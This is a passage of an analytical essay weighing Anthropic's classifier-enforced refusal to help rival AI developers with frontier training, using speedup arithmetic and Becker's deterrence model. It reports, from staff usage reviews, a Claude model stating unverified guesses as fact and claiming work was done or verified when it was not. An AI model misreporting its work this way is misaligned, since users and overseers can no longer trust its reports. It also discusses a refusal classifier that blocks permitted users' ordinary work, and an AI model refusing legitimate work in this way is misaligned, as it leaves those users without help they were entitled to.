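| National security | Developers and chip makers in adversary states | Chip design, kernels and training software | Only outside those states | Good on chips, but far too broad on nationality |
| Commercial | Competitors | Anything that helps them compete | No | Close for the contract, looser for the safeguard |

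The reason Anthropic emphasises most explains the policy least well. If an engineer at an American rival with filters and security as good as Anthropic's asked about the stalled training run, neither weak safeguards nor national security would be a reason to refuse her. Sabotage, commercial interest and concern about pace still would be.

The restriction also misses people whom the main reason should cover. A small company might take a powerful open model and strip out its refusals to answer dangerous questions, which is about as clear a case of inadequate safeguards as one could find. But fine-tuning an existing model needs no pretraining pipeline and no new chips, so a classifier for frontier development would probably let the request through. (Anthropic's other classifiers might still catch it if the work touched on biology or hacking.)

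Because Anthropic has several reasons for the policy, it can still justify the policy if one of them fails. But this also makes the policy harder to argue with, since whenever a rival shows that one reason doesn't apply to it, Anthropic can cite another. It would be more informative to ask whether Anthropic would help a competitor that had proved it was careful, because if it wouldn't, weak safeguards can't be the real obstacle.

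### Should the leading laboratory bar itself instead?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, criticized the policy in a post on X that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. Howard wrote that if the aim is to slow AI self-improvement, the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier work, and everyone else should have access to it. "By definition," he wrote, "this means the frontier doesn't advance."

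Rivals can overtake the leading laboratory. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some scale of ability and its closest rivals' models score 95. Each laboratory gains 5 points a year through its own efforts, and access to the best model adds another 5.

- Under Howard's proposal, the leader reaches 105 after a year and so do the rivals. The frontier has moved by 5 points and the gap has closed.
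- If everyone uses the best model, the leader reaches 110 and the rivals reach 105.
- If only the leader uses it, which is roughly what Anthropic's policy aims at, the leader again reaches 110 while the rivals reach 100.

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate the disagreement. Howard's rule slows the frontier without stopping it. Anthropic's rule leaves the frontier exactly where it would be without any restrictions and slows only the laboratories behind it. In a real race, the leader might ease off a little if nobody were close, so Anthropic's rule could slow the frontier indirectly. It could also speed it up, since developers push harder when they are behind, according to thezvi, who thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI in particular.

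One problem with Howard's plan is that it brings more developers up to the frontier, including any with poor safeguards. Another is that after the first year, the duty to abstain would pass to whichever laboratory had pulled ahead, and that laboratory might never have agreed to it.

His complaint about consistency is harder to answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has a model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and doesn't plan to release it. By keeping its strongest model for internal use, Anthropic is doing nearly the reverse of what Howard proposed. thezvi suggests some good reasons for holding the model back, including the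 worry that releasing it would speed up others.

Anthropic had in effect published a reply before Howard wrote. In the February report, it argues that staying among the developers of the world's most capable models lets it put extra effort into uses with large social benefits, such as life-science research. It can also work out how to make safety practices cheap enough for a competitive company to adopt, so that other developers copy them and regulators feel able to require them. Finally, it can warn the public and policymakers about AI with credibility it wouldn't otherwise have. Anthropic says it wouldn't do whatever it took to keep this position, but it believes that losing it would mean giving up a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good.

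This explains why Anthropic won't bar itself from the frontier, but not why it should hold others back, because several companies can be at the frontier at once without removing any of these benefits. The second benefit even depends on having rivals who adopt the practices. Anthropic's argument supports a ban on helping rivals only if that help would let them push Anthropic off the frontier, or if close competition forces Anthropic to cut corners on safety.

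Close competition could plausibly lead developers to cut corners. A developer with a competitor a week behind may feel unable to spend another month on testing, as one with a comfortable lead could. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and in August Axios reported that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of the company's claims about its good influence, but says it obviously can't be objective when weighing the benefits of its own existence against the risks.

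Howard's objection therefore seriously weakens the argument about pace. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own frontier research can't easily say that it refuses to help others because frontier research is moving too fast. It can still say that it would rather lead than have someone less careful lead, but that is the argument about weaker safeguards.

### Who decides whether a rival is careful enough?

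That argument depends on someone judging whether a rival's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic currently avoids the question by treating all rivals alike. If it judged them individually, it would have a conflict of interest, because finding a rival's safeguards inadequate would excuse it from helping that rival.

Anthropic's own record would also come up. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. thezvi adds that around 50,000 people were involved and that the filters were off because the traffic was labeled for internal use. If a rival had disclosed the same lapse, Anthropic could reasonably have called that rival's safeguards inadequate. The Fable 5 system card also concedes that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access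 to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. Perhaps no frontier developer qualifies if "commensurate" is read strictly.

Anthropic could answer that outsiders know about its failures only because it published them, and that a silent competitor may be hiding worse. This is a fair point, and it suggests that disclosure should be part of any standard. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes that developers test their models for four categories of risk and publish summaries of the results, along with a safety framework, a system card for each new model the rules cover, and a risk report at least every six months. Anyone could check whether a rival had done these things. But a developer with poor safeguards could still meet these requirements if it described its safeguards honestly.

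The February report includes a more demanding test. Anthropic recommends that once a model could significantly help people create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that neither ordinary use nor theft of the model would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. That would probably require security at about level four on a five-level scale from RAND, an American think tank. The test addresses the risk itself, but someone still has to judge whether the argument is strong.

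An outside reviewer could examine a rival's safety claims and look for gaps in them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already done this for part of Anthropic's own case. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but raised the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially well before AI fully automates it. METR also recommended larger and better-worded surveys of how staff use the models. A competitor would have to give the reviewers access to its files, and would only do so if Claude's help were worth the trouble.

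### The calls to slow down

During 2026 Anthropic became more willing to say that AI development should slow. In February it wasn't sure whether acceleration was harmful. By June it had written that slowing development to gain time "would likely be a good thing" if there were an effective way to do it, according to a passage in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic also argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier".

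If slower progress is better, refusing to speed up other developers looks more sensible than it did in February. The change mostly strengthens the argument about pace, which was the weakest of the safety reasons. But that argument holds only if refusing works. When one company withholds help, the others may lose a little time or buy the help elsewhere, and neither amounts to slowing the technology down. The Council on Foreign Relations article endorses Anthropic's warning but says the company understated how hard the next generation of AI will be to control.

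The calls also make Howard's question more awkward, because a company that publicly favours slower progress has to explain why it isn't slowing down itself. The usual answer is that a developer that slowed down alone would lose its place to another, just as a country may support a disarmament treaty without giving up its weapons first. That position is coherent, but it implies that a company acting alone will tend to take steps that don't threaten its lead, such as refusing to help competitors. A company that cared only about winning would refuse, and one that cared only about safety might well do the same. Anthropic could give stronger evidence of its motives by limiting its own use of Claude for frontier research, even if the limit took effect only if its rivals accepted the same one.

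## How much would the model's help speed up a rival?

A refusal slows a rival only by the extra time its next-best option takes. If Fable 5 could find the fault in the engineer's stalled training run in one hour, and her next-best option would take three, refusing delays her by two hours. How long she would need without AI doesn't matter, because she would use the next-best option instead.

Her next-best option depends on where she works and which rules she follows. A Google engineer has Gemini, while an engineer at a start-up could ask one of OpenAI's models or download an open one. If she asks Fable 5 and sets off the classifier, the fallback model answers instead, which at launch was Opus 4.8. Fable 5's gain over these alternatives varies, and is usually much smaller than you would expect from its headline scores.

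### A training task with several baselines

Some scores in the June system card allow a rough calculation. In one test, Anthropic asks Claude to make a small language model train faster. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time Claude achieves while passing every correctness test, averaged over about 30 attempts. If Claude cuts training from an hour to a minute, the score is 60.

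Mythos 5, which has the same underlying weights as Fable 5, scored 69.61. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, scored 32.64, and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 50.67. Mythos 5 therefore made training run about 2.1 times as fast as Opus 4.8 did, but only 1.4 times as fast as Opus 4.7 did.

The smaller figure is probably the better guide. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 outperforms Opus 4.7 on nearly all evaluations, so its low score here is an exception. Transcripts of the test suggest it scored low because it typically stopped after one round of follow-up optimisation and judged the result sufficient. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. An engineer who told it to keep going might recover much of the difference.

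Even the 1.4 figure is uncertain. Anthropic discovered that earlier runs of the test had used several types of processor, and it repeated them all on one type. Opus 4.7's score rose 46%, from 34.77 to 50.67, although the model hadn't changed. That increase is larger than Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.7.

The task also differs from frontier training in ways that probably exaggerate the gain. It runs on one virtual machine, where speed depends on an ordinary processor, while a frontier run uses thousands of accelerators and is often delayed by the traffic between them. The test's starting program must also be very slow for a model to be able to make it 70 times faster. Engineers at a serious AI company have already removed the obvious waste from their training code, so Claude would find much less to improve.

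The ratio of scores may understate the help in one respect, though, because further speed-ups take a person much longer to achieve than early ones. On a separate test of kernel writing, Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with 8 hours of human effort and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Mythos 5 reached about 431 on this test and Opus 4.7 about 372. The ratio is only 1.16, but a human engineer might need days to close that gap.

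### From one task to a whole project

Most of a project consists of other work. Suppose a better model makes a share *s* of the project go *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 2.13, the advantage over Opus 4.8, the project goes about 1.19 times as fast. A 100-day project would take 84 days, because 30 days of work shrink to 14 and the other 70 don't change. If the alternative is Opus 4.7, *k* is 1.37 and the project goes only 1.09 times as fast.

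The share of 0.3 is an illustration, since nobody has measured it for a rival, but the result depends heavily on it. Doubling *k* would raise the overall speedup from 1.19 to 1.30, while doubling *s* would raise it to 1.47. With *s* fixed at 0.3, even an infinitely fast model couldn't raise the speedup above 1.43, because 70 days of the work would remain.

The calculation also counts a speedup in training code as an equal speedup in the team's work. That is reasonable for the time a team spends waiting for runs to finish, but faster code doesn't shorten the time spent deciding what to run.

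### Which parts of research can the models do?

The size of *s* depends on how many kinds of research the models can do well. METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some in research and development. According to METR's findings, which Anthropic published in the June card, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's previous leading model, and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

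METR's tasks weren't hard enough to establish the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. METR concluded that the model was likely unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said a more confident assessment would need more time and information.

METR found a similar pattern when it tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic included the results in its September system card. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used three tasks. Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, a Claude model released between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1, at a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on the other two tasks, which involved open-ended research and judging conceptual arguments.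 METR suspects that much AI research is more like these two tasks than the competition, because feedback is sparse and expensive and researchers have to predict what will work before they try it.

The model's help could be more valuable to a follower than to the leader. A developer reproducing what others did last year knows that it can be done and roughly what success looks like, so more of its remaining work is engineering with a clear target. Anthropic reports that its own gains are concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". If so, *s* could well be higher at a lagging rival than at Anthropic, though no one appears to have tested this.

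The closest published test to the engineer's question is CoBench, an internal Anthropic evaluation. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% in the August risk report, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

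In September, on a slightly larger set of problems, Opus 5 did better than both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that this may be an artifact of the test, since its staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Under the June rule, flagged requests go to the most recent Opus model. If Anthropic has kept to that rule, an engineer whose question about a stalled run was blocked in Fable 5 could have received an equally good diagnosis from Opus 5 once it was released.

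She would also have to check the model's work. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 by its own staff and found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, an employee asked it to watch a new software release for errors. It reported no problems because it had searched for only one type of error, while 77,000 of another type accumulated. A similar mistake about a stalled training run could lose her more time than the model had saved.

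### How much has Anthropic sped itself up?

Anthropic has used its best models heavily and without the restrictions it places on others, so its own experience is a useful guide to what a rival might gain. Its measurements vary widely depending on what it counts.

Counting lines of code gives the highest estimate of the speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines per day as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In April, technical staff using Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, though METR suspects that even these estimates were too high. Anthropic put the resulting increase in its overall rate of progress at less than twofold.

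The gap between the last two figures is about what Amdahl's law would predict. Doing part of the work four times faster doubles the overall speed only if that part originally took two-thirds of the time. The rest of the time might include waiting for experiments to finish or for chips to become free.

The figure of less than two is also relative to having no AI, whereas a rival that loses access to Fable 5 can still use Opus 4.8 or something similar. If all of Claude's help doesn't double Anthropic's pace, using Fable 5 instead of the next-best model is very unlikely to double a rival's, unless the models suit the rival's work much better than they suit Anthropic's.

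METR examined how far an earlier set of these internal measurements could be trusted in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In February, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

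Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review but dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

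METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6, which had by then been public for months, had automated any important field. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but allowed it without redactions. So the February conclusion was probably right, but a survey like this could easily miss a speed-up of 20% or 50%.

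Anthropic has since relied more on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview was, which suggests a single jump in April and no further acceleration. But AI can contribute a lot even when the trend is steady. If research gets harder each year, progress without AI might have slowed to 70% of its old rate. AI help that restored the old rate would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.4, with no change in the trend. Anthropic hints at this when it writes that its use of recent models has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress".

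### Can Anthropic restrict help that hasn't doubled its own pace?

In the June system card, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. It also announced there that it would restrict help with frontier development because it was worried about acceleration. These positions seem inconsistent, because if Claude isn't speeding up AI research enough to cross Anthropic's own threshold, it is unclear why it should matter who uses it.

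Part of the answer is that the threshold has a different purpose. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a sign that research may be starting to automate itself, which would call for much stronger precautions inside the company. According to thezvi, the August risk report describes the doubling as "a potential early warning". Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop that multiplies effective progress between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. A model can fall far short of starting such a loop and still help a competitor finish a project two months early.

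The February risk report also treated the two concerns separately: its caveat about speeding up other developers applied whether or not Anthropic's own pace doubled. Anthropic called the effect on other developers inherently difficult to quantify.

METR has warned that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it, which supports some caution even below the threshold. By August, Axios was reporting that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating. The company was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The doubling test also depends on lagging indicators, so a company that waited for a clear result before restricting anything would probably act late.

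The position is therefore consistent, but that doesn't make the restriction worthwhile. Its benefit depends on how much more a rival gains from Fable 5 than from the fallback models, which Anthropic doesn't estimate when explaining the safeguard. The gain looks modest on the scores Anthropic has published. A stronger defence of the restriction is that the gain may grow as models learn to handle more of the research and *s* rises. But the fallback models are improving too, so the gain will grow only if Anthropic's best model pulls further ahead of them.

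### What else does a rival need?

The model's advice doesn't give a rival more chips, money or people. A developer that can afford only one large training run a year might use the model's help to make that run more successful or finish it sooner, but it still couldn't afford a second.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several such bottlenecks: expensive experiments, the need to retrain new models from scratch, and diminishing returns to finding software improvements. It argues that none of them is decisive and that a period of dramatically faster progress is still a real possibility. That argument concerns a developer whose AI does much of the research. The bottlenecks limit a rival more if it has few chips and wants help with its code, because it can't run many of the experiments the model suggests.

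The effect of staff expertise is less clear. In Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more out of the model. If the same is true of AI research, Fable 5 would help strong laboratories most, and weak ones would also catch fewer of its mistakes. But in a biology exercise with six small teams, teams of generalist biologists outperformed teams with specialists in the relevant plant disease, which suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise. Six teams are too few to settle the question even in biology.

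### How far behind is the next-best model?

If Anthropic alone refuses, the rival can use another company's best model, which may be nearly as good. If every leading company refuses and can enforce it, the rival has to use its own model or an open one. Together, the companies could therefore withhold at most the advantage their models have over the best open models, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

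Anthropic's training test gives some idea of how much the lag matters, because older Claude models can stand in for alternatives that trail Mythos 5 by different amounts. The last two columns again assume that 30% of the project speeds up.

| Best alternative is as good as | Released before Mythos 5 by | Advantage of Mythos 5 on the task | Speed of whole project | Time saved on a 12-month project |
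|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A few months at most | 1.4 times | 1.09 times | 1.0 month |
| Opus 4.6 | About 4 months | 2.3 times | 1.20 times | 2.0 months |
| Opus 4.5 | About 6 months | 4.2 times | 1.30 times | 2.7 months |
| Opus 4 | Just over a year | 17.6 times | 1.39 times | 3.4 months |

As the lag grows, the advantage on the task grows far faster than the time saved, because 70% of the project never speeds up. A rival whose best alternative is a year old would lose about three and a half months in a year, and one with access to something like Opus 4.7 would lose one month. These estimates are only as reliable as the test and the assumed share. They probably understate the effect of a long lag, since a year-old model is worse at nearly everything and *s* would be larger.

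Any particular advantage also lasts only a short time. On Anthropic's capability index, as recalculated in September, Mythos 5 scores 159.46, Opus 5 scores 160.73 and Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98. The margins of error overlap heavily, but Opus 5 had at least matched the model whose help Anthropic began restricting in June. thezvi estimates that 1.5 points on the index is about a month of progress. By that measure, a rival that had to use Opus 5 instead of Fable 5.1 in September was using a model less than a month behind.

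## Does a ban by contract alone favour the developers who break it?

By the estimates above, a rival that works without Fable 5 might lose one to three months on a year-long project. If the ban relies on a contract alone, only rivals that obey it lose that time.

Anthropic's stated reason for adding a safeguard was that a ban by contract alone favours the developers who break it. In the June 2026 system card, it wrote that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks its terms, but that enforcing the restriction through classifiers "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The card's first version, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes at length, has the same sentence with "our safeguards" in place of classifiers. Anthropic changed the mechanism two days later.

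That reason is about how to enforce a ban and doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have one. Writers who disagree about the ban itself could all accept Anthropic's remark about willing violators without changing their minds. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, was glad that Anthropic had decided to tell users when the safeguard is active, but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, thought the measure had far more to do with protecting Anthropic's competitive position. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's reasons for keeping others from building frontier models with Fable as legitimate, even if some of them are competitive.

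Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A contract restrains only developers that are honest or afraid of being caught.
2. Some developers are neither, and their accounts don't reveal who they are.
3. These developers are less careful with powerful models than those that obey.
4. A safeguard acts on the request, whoever sends it, so it reaches these developers too.

If all four premises hold, then under a contract alone, only the developers that ignore it get help, and they are the ones Anthropic should least want to help. Without the premise about carelessness, the argument would show only that the contract is unfair to rivals that obey it.

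### When does it pay to break the terms?

The economist Gary Becker worked out the logic of deterrence in a 1968 article that covers everything from murder to traffic offences. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the article, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and resources on something else. For a developer that is indifferent to risk, this means breaking the terms whenever

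gain > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose Claude's help is worth $10 million to a rival, Anthropic has a 5% chance of catching it, and the penalty is $2 million, roughly what the cap on damages would allow if the rival had paid that much in fees over the year. The expected penalty is $100,000, a hundredth of the gain. Even certain detection wouldn't deter this rival, because $2 million is less than $10 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million. (These figures are invented, apart from the rule that caps the damages.)

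A contract therefore won't restrain every developer that fears getting caught, because a developer may value the help enough to break the terms anyway.

Besides paying damages, a rival might lose Claude for all its other work or have to explain itself to investors. These penalties vary a lot between developers. Meta, which reportedly restricted its staff's use of Claude partly to avoid legal trouble, is a large public company with much to lose, while a firm that works through false accounts risks little more than those accounts. Honesty matters too, and Becker includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the influences on how often they offend.

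Anthropic could try to raise either the chance of detection or the penalty. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this is true of offenders who like risk. If Anthropic caught half as many violators but punished each of them twice as hard, a developer indifferent to risk would behave as before, while one that likes risk would break the terms more often. A developer far behind its competitors might well like risk, since playing safe would leave it behind. Anthropic would then do better to catch more violators than to threaten them with larger claims.

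But catching violators costs money. Becker's article is largely about how many offenders a society should leave unpunished given that cost, and a company faces the same choice. Anthropic could investigate every account that asks about training code, but that would be expensive and would wrongly put many legitimate customers, such as weather services, under suspicion. A sensible company would investigate far fewer accounts, so some violators would keep theirs.

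Becker treats private protection against crime, such as burglar alarms and guards, separately from punishment. A safeguard is closer to protection, because it lowers the gain from breaking the terms rather than raising the expected penalty. If it blocks 80% of the help, the rival's gain falls from $10 million to about $2 million. That is still 20 times the expected penalty, so the rival would keep breaking the terms.

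There is reasonable evidence that some developers aren't deterred by the terms. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported ran through thousands of accounts, though both reports rest largely on the word of the company that complained. Comparable evidence about development help is scarce, perhaps because such help leaves little trace. That is also why Anthropic would want to inspect requests, since if it could recognise violators from their accounts, it could close those accounts instead.

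### Three policies compared

A simple example helps show what the contract and the safeguard each do. Suppose two rivals each progress at a speed of 1 without Fable 5, and its help adds 0.3. One rival honours the terms and the other breaks them. Detection removes 20% of the violator's gain, for instance because Anthropic closes some of the violator's accounts partway through a project. The safeguard then blocks 80% of what remains. These numbers are illustrative, and 0.3 is probably more than a rival with access to another recent model would gain.

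Under open access, both rivals reach 1.3. With a contract alone, the honest rival stays at 1.0, while the dishonest one keeps 80% of the 0.3 gain and reaches 1.24. Adding the safeguard cuts that 0.24 gain to a fifth, so the dishonest rival reaches 1.048.

| Policy | Honest rival's speed | Dishonest rival's speed | Dishonest rival's head start on a 12-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 1.3 | 1.3 | None |
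| Contract alone | 1.0 | 1.24 | 2.3 months |
| Contract plus safeguard | 1.0 | 1.048 | 0.5 months |

The contract favours the dishonest rival only by comparison with the honest one. Both progress more slowly than under open access, the dishonest rival by 0.06 and the honest one by 0.3. If Anthropic wants to slow its rivals and doesn't care which of them is ahead, even a badly enforced ban is better than none.

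The contract is worse than open access only if the dishonest rival's lead does harm of its own, which it could. If a careless developer builds a model that can help design pathogens two months before a careful one does, the careful developer has less chance to study the danger and warn people. The lead can also grow. The honest rival may lose customers and investors to the violator, then conclude that it can't afford to obey either. In Becker's terms, each new violator increases what the others would gain from breaking the contract.

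Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar argument about pausing. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

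The worry is weaker for Claude because Anthropic is a third competitor and uses its own model without these restrictions. If it started level with the others, it would progress at 1.3 and stay ahead of a violator at 1.24. If Anthropic is as careful as it believes it is, a careful developer would then still reach each dangerous capability first, and the order of the companies behind it would matter less.

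People who dislike any developer having a lead may object more to Anthropic's. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard's complaint that under Anthropic's policy the frontier advances and "power imbalance increases". In the model, the violator trails Anthropic by 0.06 under the contract alone and by about 0.25 with the safeguard. The safeguard shrinks the violator's lead over compliant developers but enlarges Anthropic's lead over the violator, and whether that is an improvement depends on how far one trusts Anthropic.

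### How harmful would the lead have to be?

Suppose each unit of speed that Claude adds to the dishonest rival does 1 unit of harm, and each unit it adds to the honest rival does 0.5, because the honest rival is assumed to be more careful. Let *w* be the harm done by each unit of the dishonest rival's lead. Total harm is then

- 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 under open access;
- 0.24 + 0.24*w* under the contract alone;
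- 0.048 + 0.048*w* under the contract plus safeguard.

The contract alone is worse than open access when 0.24 + 0.24*w* exceeds 0.45, or when *w* is greater than 0.875. For the contract to be worse, each unit of the dishonest rival's lead over the honest one must do nearly as much harm as each unit of its extra speed.

| Harm per unit of lead (*w*) | Open access | Contract alone | Contract plus safeguard |
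|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.144 |

The threshold doesn't depend on how useful Claude is. If the help added 0.1 instead of 0.3, every figure in the table would fall by two-thirds, and the contract would still become worse than open access at 0.875. So the previous section's doubts about the size of the gain affect how much the choice matters, but not which policy is better.

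The threshold depends on how one values the honest rival's extra speed. If that speed is harmless, the threshold falls to 0.25. If it does good, say because the rival would use the time for safety research, the contract alone could be worse than open access even if the lead did no harm. With these numbers, that happens once each unit of the honest rival's speed does more than 0.2 units of good. The threshold is 1.5 for someone who worries about the pace of the whole field and counts the honest rival's speed as just as harmful as the dishonest one's.

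The selection effect therefore matters most to people who fear careless developers and least to people who fear the pace of AI development. Anthropic mentions both concerns in the system card. If the concern is carelessness, a contract alone looks bad, but so does refusing to help careful developers. Refusing everyone makes sense to people worried about pace, but a contract that some developers break already achieves much of the slowdown they want.

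Better detection also raises the threshold. If Anthropic could remove half of the violator's gain instead of a fifth, *w* would have to exceed 2 before the contract did more harm than open access. Having more honest rivals raises the threshold too, because a ban that most developers obey prevents most of the acceleration, even if the one that disobeys is the worst of them. With nine honest rivals and one dishonest one, open access would do 1.65 units of harm, while the contract alone would still do only 0.24 plus the harm from the violator's lead over the others. If that lead is counted once, *w* would have to be nearly 6 for the contract to do more harm.

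### Enforce the ban or drop it?

The selection effect gives Anthropic a reason to change an unenforced ban, but dropping the ban would also remove the effect. In the model, open access eliminates the dishonest rival's lead, while the safeguard leaves a lead of 0.048. The safeguard still scores better in the table because it also slows that rival down.

Anthropic faced the same problem in its scaling policy and responded by loosening a restraint. It used to commit itself to certain safety measures whatever its competitors did, but it couldn't make them do the same. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. With Claude, Anthropic can try to impose the restriction on everyone because it controls the product. But if the safeguard didn't work on violators, the reasoning in the scaling policy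 would favour giving honest rivals the same help.

Suppose, in the same model, that Anthropic kept the safeguard but removed the ban from its contract. Each rival would get a fifth of the help and reach 1.06, neither would lead the other, and total harm would be 0.09. With both the contract and the safeguard, harm is 0.048 + 0.048*w, which exceeds 0.09 when w is above the same threshold of 0.875. Anyone who thinks the lead is harmful enough to make the contract alone worse than open access should therefore also think the safeguard works better without the contract.

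The difference would be small at most plausible weights, and Anthropic has other uses for the contract, such as closing accounts that distill its models. The comparison also assumes that the classifier would treat both rivals' requests alike. But it does show that the argument about willing violators is an argument against relying on promises. If Anthropic adds a classifier to the contract, it still relies on promises for everything the classifier misses.

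### Whom the safeguard slows down

The honest rival progresses at a speed of 1.0 with or without the safeguard, because it had already given up the help. The safeguard's whole benefit comes from slowing violators from 1.24 to 1.048.

An honest rival might welcome the safeguard. Under the contract alone, a violator finishes a year's work more than two months before the honest rival does, and the safeguard cuts that lead to about two weeks. If Meta did give up some of Claude's help while a competitor kept using it, Meta would have a commercial interest in Anthropic enforcing the rule properly. The complaint that Anthropic is holding rivals back applies mainly to the ban, which honest rivals were already following.

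The safeguard also affects people the ban never covered. The weather service from the earlier example isn't building a competitor, so under the contract it gets Claude's full help and progresses at 1.3. If the classifier mistakenly blocks a tenth of that help, the service slows to 1.27, a loss of 0.03. The dishonest rival loses 0.192, more than six times as much, but there may be far more than six weather services, universities and hospitals for every violator. A well-targeted classifier would wrongly block much less than a tenth of their help, and each unit of their work may do more or less good than a unit of the violator's work does harm. Still, enforcement can easily slow permitted users more in total than it slows violators.

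Goldman reports that Anthropic originally estimated its restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Training a large model is rare, so violators' requests would also make up a tiny share of traffic. The estimate doesn't show how many of the affected requests came from rivals and how many from people Anthropic didn't want to stop.

### Are developers who break the terms less careful?

Many people, including the doctoral student and the safety researcher discussed earlier, could break Anthropic's terms without being careless about anything dangerous. Volunteers on a project that releases its models for free might not realise that it counts as a competitor.

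Obeying the terms is weak evidence that a developer is careful about safety. A large company may obey because its lawyers insist, yet have an understaffed safety team and filters that are easy to get past. Another may obey because it has a good model of its own and gives up very little by not using Claude.

Becker gives a more general reason for doubt. In his model, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose from crime. If so, a developer that breaks the terms probably has more to gain from Claude or less to fear from Anthropic. A start-up that lags behind its rivals fits this description regardless of its views on bioweapons.

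Under the same model, however, the premise could still be true. Developers put safeguards on their models partly because they fear lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. A firm that is hard to sue for breaking a contract may also be hard to sue for releasing a dangerous model. If so, violators would tend to have weaker safeguards, even if their staff were as conscientious as anyone else's, because they would have less to fear from either kind of misbehaviour. This seems the most plausible case for the premise, but it supports only a tendency, and perhaps not a strong one.

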